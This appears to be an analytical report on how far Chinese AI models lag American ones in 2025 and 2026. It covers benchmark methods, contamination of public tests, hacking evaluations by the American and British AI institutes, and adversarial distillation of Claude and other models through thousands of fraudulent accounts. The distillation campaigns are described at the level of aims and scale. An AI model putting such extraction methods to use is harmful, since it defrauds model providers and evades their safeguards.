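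CAISI counts two of its benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. V4 Pro is 16 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on these. But it is also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which come from a platform run by Arizona State University and which CAISI doesn't count as held out. Familiarity with public questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. V4 Pro may be weaker at hacking and unusual puzzles than at mathematics.

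The two reports also used different reference models. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with American models from February and March 2026. CAISI added GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week as V4 Pro. Including GPT-5.5 makes V4 Pro's gap to the frontier look much larger in points. It has less effect on the lag, which depends on when American models reached V4 Pro's current level.

### Objections to CAISI's result

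CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to be ahead, and it built two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro does worst. Critics of the evaluation noted that outsiders can't check results on tests only CAISI can run, and that a Chinese agency might reach the opposite conclusion with its own tests. In partial reply, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. V4 Pro also does badly on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation created. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA.

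CAISI's method of combining the scores is easier to criticize. It gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so those two tests and PortBench make up about half of the weight for V4 Pro. CAISI's formula also assumes that every task separates strong and weak models equally well, which the ECI does not assume for benchmarks. Finally, it reduces uneven performance to one number. V4 Pro matches models from early 2026 in mathematics but is much further behind in abstract puzzles, so different weights would produce a different lag from the same scores.

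Token limits may also have played a part. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, over six points lower for V4 Pro and less than two lower for Opus. CAISI warns that its scores on this test are usually lower than other people's, probably because of its prompts, its tools and the number of tokens it allows. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model for about the same result. A fixed limit would lower such a model's score more. But needing more tokens is also a weakness, since the model costs more to run and requires more chips.

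Other estimates of V4 Pro's lag are shorter. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Council on Foreign Relations inferred a lag of about six months from DeepSeek's comparisons, broadly in line with an American lead of seven months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimates only 2.2 months, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis on which V4 Pro equals Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. scaling01 points out that Artificial Analysis sets the index's weights by hand and gives 58% of the weight to tool-use tasks and short coding problems. This makes the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability.

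The eight-month figure is a better guide than the 2.2-month one to how V4 Pro handles tasks its developers did not prepare it for. But it depends heavily on three tests, so it would be weak evidence if nobody else had found anything similar.

### Public and private tests

Ihle's study did find something similar. He works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. He compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, using a simple procedure:

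1. Divide each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually every five percentage points.
2. Start a clock when the first closed model passes a threshold, and stop it when the first open model does.
3. Assign the resulting lag to the date when the open model came out.

OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025. Each threshold counts as a lag of 4.3 months at the later date. Thresholds that no open model has passed yet don't count. Ihle applies this rule to every date, so he can compare the lag at different times even though the rule may seem to favour open models.

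From about 110 such crossings, he found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. He attributes the difference to developers of open models not fully removing test questions from their training data, tuning their models to do well on known tests, or both. He told Hindustan Times that Chinese labs seem to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. He also suspects that the lag in real work is even longer, because large American companies learn more from business customers, but he calls this speculation.

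Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, also assumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they want to be seen as right behind the best American models. But it considers this a naive explanation for their results on its own, because the models are good. Ihle's pattern also has exceptions. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis published only after GLM-5.2 came out.

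Private tests have their own problems, and several of them would make the lag look longer than it is:

- Testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that promise not to keep the questions, and these companies sometimes run the models badly.
- OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and companies can see some ARC-AGI questions when their models take the test. Either could have raised the scores of closed models.
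- Closed models often take more tests, so one of them is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck.

The public scores are also less reliable because many of those for older benchmarks come from the developers themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which crossings to count, although Ihle overruled it in some cases.

The private benchmarks differ from the public ones in subject as well as secrecy. All three benchmarks that Ihle classes as reasoning are private, and they have the longest lags. As with CAISI's tests, this makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from test preparation and how much from a real weakness in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Either way, public scores alone make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are on new tasks.

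### What does a lead of 2.7% mean?

In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the scores behind this figure, which come from Arena, formerly LMSys, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, so a 2.7% lead puts ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 about 39 points lower, at 1,464.

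Arena's points predict how often users will prefer one model to another. Ignoring ties, the American model's expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56

Users would therefore choose Claude's answer about 56% of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score is meaningless because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, users' votes would stay the same but the lead would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%.

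The same figures give a rough estimate of the lag. In February 2025, R1 had 1,400 points and o1 was 0.4% ahead, at about 1,406. The American score rose by 97 points in the 13 months to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a lead of 39 points, or 2.7%, equals a lag of about five months. This estimate assumes steady progress and scores that stay comparable over time. The lag implied by a given lead depends on how fast the frontier moves.

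### Why do eight points equal four months?

A similar puzzle appears in Epoch AI's figures for open and closed models. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI gave an average lag of four months and an average score gap of eight points. But the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which implies

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Even at 15 points a year, the result would be 6.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time with a random selection of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even when its best estimate is lower than the closed model's. When Epoch AI required the open model's best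 estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to what the simple division gives.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of rule can change the lag, even when the scores stay the same. It came out on 20 April 2026 with an estimated 151.6 points. By the strict rule, it had passed GPT-5.1 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.5 points, so its lag was five months. If the looser rule treats K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with the GPT-5.2 models of December, which were two to three points ahead, the lag falls to two and a half months, because the next leader, GPT-5.3 Codex, came out on 5 February.

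The small remaining difference comes from the uneven pace of releases. Dividing the score gap by 14 points a year assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it jumped by about three points when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and then rose by less than one point until February. When the frontier jumps, the score gap grows at once, but the lag grows only as time passes. The average lag over a few months therefore depends on when the jumps occurred.

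Both rules are valid. The looser one measures the lag from the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better, while the strict one measures it from the date when a closed model first beat the open model's best-estimate score. The four-month figure should be quoted with the rule it depends on, and should not be compared directly with Epoch AI's seven-month average for China, which uses the one-point rule.

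### Models that the public can't use

All these estimates compare released models. If an American lab uses a model internally for months before releasing it, the frontier reaches that model's level earlier than release dates indicate. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add four months to the time a Chinese lab needed to match it. The announced version may have differed from the released one.

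Chinese labs also have unreleased models, however, and DeepSeek already had an early relative of R1 when it published V3. Only the difference between American and Chinese release delays changes the lag. scaling01 suggests that American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly, which might add a month. This is a guess, since neither side publishes when its models finished training.

A lab can also keep its best model from the public. Counting that model increases the score gap and the forward-looking lag, but doesn't necessarily change the ordinary lag. For example, scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. Including it raises K2.6's score gap in late April from about six points to more than nine. The ordinary lag stays the same because the date on which American models passed K2.6's level doesn't change.

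### Which skills, and whose models?

An average lag can hide large differences between skills. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post from a company that sells AI services, used 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. It found that open models were only a month or two behind in coding but just under five months behind on average. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 Pro beat every model it was compared with in competition programming but answered 57.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

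Even within one field, the lag depends on the type of task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists later measurements, puts open models six to seven months behind in hacking and about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Most of these lags are longer than the four months Epoch AI found with its general index.

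AI research is the skill that matters for the scenarios, because in AI 2027 a small lag grows once models start to speed up their own development. Coding is the closest skill that most benchmarks measure, but researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret unclear results. If Chinese models catch up first in coding, an index weighted heavily toward coding will understate the lag in AI research.

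Many of the estimates also use the lag of open-weight models as a proxy for China's. This works fairly well for 2025 and 2026, when the best open models were mostly Chinese. Ihle repeated his analysis with only Chinese open models and got nearly the same results from July 2024 on. Before that, the Chinese lag was longer than the lag for open models overall, because Meta's Llama models were often the best open ones. This helps explain why Epoch AI's average for open models from January 2023 to October 2025 is only three months, while its average for Chinese models over nearly the same period is seven.

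The substitution can also make China look weaker than it is, since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus was the best Chinese model for about a week in April 2026, until Z.ai released GLM-5.1. The effect on the index was tiny, but it would be larger if companies such as ByteDance, whose model was the best Chinese one on Arena in March, built a clear lead over the open-weight labs.

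## Did the lag shrink, hold or grow between R1 and the end of 2026?

In January 2025, R1 matched what o1-preview had achieved 4.3 months earlier. A year and a half later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's scale. Between those two releases the lag was often longer, and in the autumn of 2026 the American labs made another jump in capability.

The lag went through similar swings before R1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains that OpenAI spent much of 2023 and 2024 making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, which gave others time to catch up. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, but OpenAI had already reopened the gap with o1-preview.

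### From R1 to the end of 2025

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. The only measured lag for this period concerns hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts open-weight models from January to September 2025 six to ten months behind the frontier. AISI tested the models internally and gives only the range, so it's unclear where any single model stood.

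Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November and claimed records in reasoning, coding and tool use. A co-founder of Hugging Face asked whether to expect a new DeepSeek moment every couple of months. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, still saw a lag of about four to six months, according to The Digital Insider's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot outperforms GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). CAISI found K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. CAISI was more struck that several Chinese companies could now build models at this level.

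By Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek's V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind when it came out in December, a longer lag than R1's in January. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also published in December, gives a lag of four to eight months for open models, based on other people's data.

### GLM-5.2 and the tests behind it

CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in April 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months.

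A fall in the lag from eight months to six within eight weeks would be fast. Because GLM-5.2 came out later than V4 Pro, it would have had to reach a level about four months further along the path of American progress. CAISI's scores, shown in per cent in the table, hardly reflect such an advance.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 57.2 |
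| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

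GLM-5.2 is within about two points of V4 Pro on every test outside hacking. The list of tests also no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, which had accounted for much of V4 Pro's lag. Much of the apparent gain since April may therefore come from improved hacking ability and the change in tests. CAISI's estimates of eight and six months are both reasonable, but they are poor evidence of a trend.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. Opus 4.8 was then less than three weeks old. The claim holds on the public Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 18 points behind even Opus 4.6. Ihle had found the same difference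 between public and private tests.

### Is the lag in hacking shrinking?

AISI's July 2026 study is the best evidence for a shrinking lag, because one institute measured both periods. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI says the lag fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months.

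AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The one it describes, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats these networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

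One company's technology chief, quoted by NDTV, read too much into the study by concluding that the gap is "collapsing exponentially" and will soon be gone. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one comes from only two models. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that an AISI official still put the lag at five to seven months in June.

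AISI warns against inferring the lag in other skills from these results. It also doesn't claim that open models will soon repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen in hacking.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, a date given in TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. It became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, and Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old.

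Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lags by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. scaling01 calculates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months from the Artificial Analysis index, which supports his claim.

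Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, where K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks test vision or tool use, and none test hacking or long texts. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01's preliminary ECI score for K3 is 155.5, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that such a score lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was a large step, but about as large as expected by July.

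The British and American institutes then tested K3's hacking together, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests:

- **ExploitBench** contains 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.
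- **The Last Ones** is the simulated network from AISI's study. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall score comes from ExploitBench alone. They compared K3 with American models whose external safeguards the testers had switched off, which ordinary users can't do.

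Many people have since repeated that this assessment puts K3 six months behind in hacking, but the published text gives no lag in months. The figure appears in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), an interview in which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the assessment implies a lag of about six months. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, which allows a rough check. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and AISI had rated it equal to Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. Opus 4.6 is five months older than K3, and Opus 4.5 is almost eight months older, so K3's lag should be below five months on the first measure and below eight on the second. McGuire's estimate of six months is plausible.

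McGuire estimates the overall lag at six to eight months and thinks China is "not falling further behind". He wants the United States to cut Chinese labs off from American chips, so he has no reason to understate how close they are.

### Task length

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag by task length, with data from METR. METR is a research organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later.

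This is close to Epoch AI's four months, but Mozilla also reports that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, the open models would catch up within a year. During a lag of 4.4 months, closed models gain

4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings

Open models gain about 0.26 doublings a month and closed ones 0.18, so the difference would disappear after

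0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

The result depends almost entirely on the rate of improvement for closed models. scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models at about four months. If that is right for closed models, open models are improving at nearly the same speed and the lag will stay the same. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the report doesn't predict that open models will catch up. One of its captions reads "the gap resets every release cycle".

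### Autumn 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It tied with K3 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3 had scored 57 in July, so even scores from the same summer are not strictly comparable.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch AI had found a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The underlying work, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier, but it uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking, so the result can't be taken as a measure of general ability.

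Anthropic's figures suggest a slightly shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had done when Anthropic announced it in April. On Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 also solved 4% of a harder set of tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had solved none. These results would put GLM-5.3's lag at four to six months. Anthropic had an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is powerful, because it was arguing that powerful open models without safeguards are dangerous.

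The "up to nine months" in the Tom's Hardware headline is hypothetical. The article starts from a lag of three to six months and supposes that it could grow to nine if American labs restrict distillation further.

It also cites the Artificial Analysis index, where the distance between the best American and the best Chinese model has grown dramatically:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference |
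|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6: 53 | GLM-5: 50 | 3 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| Late November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The early figures come from DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In September, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index, which uses different tests, and K3's score fell from about 60 points to 44 although the model had not changed. Some of the increase from three to nine points must come from the new tests. Tom's Hardware mentions further changes in the weeks before its November article, including tests of how often a model invents facts. Chinese models do worse on those tests, so the last two rows may not be fully comparable either.

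Still, the American frontier gained 14 points on Epoch AI's general index in five months, as much as it usually gains in a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 160 in June, and *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

American models passed K3's level in February or March 2026, and the jump doesn't change that. If K3 had still been the best Chinese model on 11 November, China's lag would have been eight to nine months, because almost four months had passed since K3's release. K3.1 Pro is probably better than K3, so the true lag was probably shorter.

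One source, however, shows the gap shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, measures the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. The gap averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Воробьева reports that it was about 3% by October. The latest fall is largely due to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of tests, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a difference of 2.8%. But only three Chinese models were among the top 15. Percentage gaps like these also shrink when the best models approach a test's maximum score.

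Two estimates from the start of December are close to the older average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, but bases this mainly on Epoch AI's average since 2023, so it is weak evidence about the lag in the autumn.

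### A steady lag with large swings

The table lists the main releases with the lag at the time each came out. "Hacking" marks estimates that cover only that skill.

| Model | Released | Nearest earlier American model | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4.3 months | Ihle |
| Qwen3 and Kimi K2 | April and July 2025 | none named | 6–10 months (hacking, all open models of the period) | AISI |
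| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | none named | 4–6 months | Lambert |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 months | from Epoch AI's scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
| | | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months (hacking, short tasks) | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| | | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months (hacking, short tasks) | AISI |
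| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro (February and March 2026) | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | none named | 6–7 months (hacking) | Barry |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | none named | only a score gap: about 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | by November 2026 | none named | only a score gap: 18 points | from Artificial Analysis's scores |

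The column of lags shows no clear trend. Most are between four and eight months, and they vary as much between methods as between dates. The few comparisons that use one method disagree. AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, while Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly longer one than Epoch AI's October 2025 figure of three months. On Epoch AI's scale, the Chinese lag probably shrank between V3.2 in December and K3 in July. Without a comparable score for K3.1 Pro, it is hard to say whether the lag grew again afterwards.

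The frontier moved a long way in almost two years, and Chinese labs had to improve about as fast as the American ones to stay six months behind. This steady lag fits AI 2027's narrow band better than Aschenbrenner's default of a growing American lead, though his default assumed that secrets would not leak.

AI 2027 put the lag at six months in mid-2026, the same as CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the scenario also counts models that the American leader has not released. ChinaTalk would add two months for these, bringing the lag to about eight months. AI 2027 may therefore have placed China slightly too close to the frontier, but the error is small compared with the disagreement between estimates of the lag.

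The autumn jump also fits a less obvious part of AI 2027, in which the same number of months comes to represent more progress. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag equals seven points on Epoch AI's index, but the frontier gained 14 points in the five months between June and November 2026. Release dates explain part of this, because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, in April. Counted from then, the gain is 13 points in seven months, still well above the usual rate. If American labs keep up that pace, Chinese labs could stay six months behind and have models that are much weaker relative to American ones than they were in 2025.

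## How much of the catch-up came from training on American models' outputs?

For almost two years, Chinese labs kept pace with American ones while using far fewer chips. American labs attribute much of this to distillation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap that China's shortage of compute would otherwise cause. Neither *Situational Awareness* nor AI 2027 factored distillation into China's progress, so if the estimate is right, both left out one of China's main ways of keeping up.

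### What a model learns from another model's answers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American labs founded, uses "teacher" for the model that gives the answers and "student" for the model that trains on them in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher assigned to each possible answer. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a closed model's customers don't get the information this requires. A Chinese lab that distils Claude therefore gets only written answers to train its student on.

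CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use the stronger model:

- It writes new problems and solutions, which become training examples.
- It reasons step by step, and the student learns to imitate the steps.
- It cleans the lab's existing data by removing duplicates and errors.
- It grades the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

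Lambert thinks most distillation is routine processing of existing data. Using a model to grade another model's work could matter more as tasks get longer, because a program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a whole codebase has been correctly rewritten in a different programming language.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI compares the results by model size.

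| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of its teacher's ability a small student keeps depends on the test. The smallest one solves 84% of the problems on MATH but only 29% on AIME, which is harder. Its 34% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several when measured by GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more when measured by MATH. It also suspects that distilled models are more likely to do well only on the tests their developers had in mind.

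A July 2026 study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* gives another measure. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. This is a large gain, but it only compares the small model's scores before and after distillation. Measuring how much a lab saves through distillation would require comparing that model with one that received the same investment in another kind of training.

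The evidence on broader skills is thinner. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from the large ones, come close to them on some measures. For example, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold across a wide range of skills.

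Distillation doesn't pass on all of a model's behavior. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that models distilled from Chinese models did not inherit their censorship, although the researchers could not say why.

### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation around the time of R1's release in January 2025, claiming that DeepSeek had extracted the reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide. Judging by R1-Zero, DeepSeek didn't need that reasoning, though some may have gone into R1.

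In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence of organised distillation, as Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, describe. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning, without naming who was behind it. Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

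| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges make up less than 1% of the total. Lambert calls them a small experiment and expected them to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates are enough to distil R1.

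Anthropic's next report, from September 2026, covered more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. If Lambert's assumption also held for the full 180 million, they would contain 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens, or 12 to 30% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. This is only a rough upper limit, since an agent's messages contain a lot of text that nobody would train on.

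Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's attribution of the accounts. Anthropic can see what someone asked Claude but not what a lab did with the answers, so even an accurate count measures attempts to collect data, not how much the data helped. All three American companies also compete with the firms they accuse or suspect.

Other evidence supports the basic charge. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe deliberate efforts to distil the reasoning of leading models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have learned this from chatbot answers on ordinary web pages.

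CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because successful companies in a very competitive market would not otherwise invest in it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. Buying answers from Claude is far cheaper and less risky than building a data centre, so a lab could sensibly do it for a modest gain.

### Washington's response and the Chinese replies

On 23 April 2026, the White House's science and technology office issued a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, to distil American models. The office announced that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and develop defences with them, according to Security Management. The day before, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

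*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House later accused Moonshot of using cloud services in Thailand to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia's latest chips. This accusation has no bearing on whether Moonshot also trained K3 on an American model's answers.

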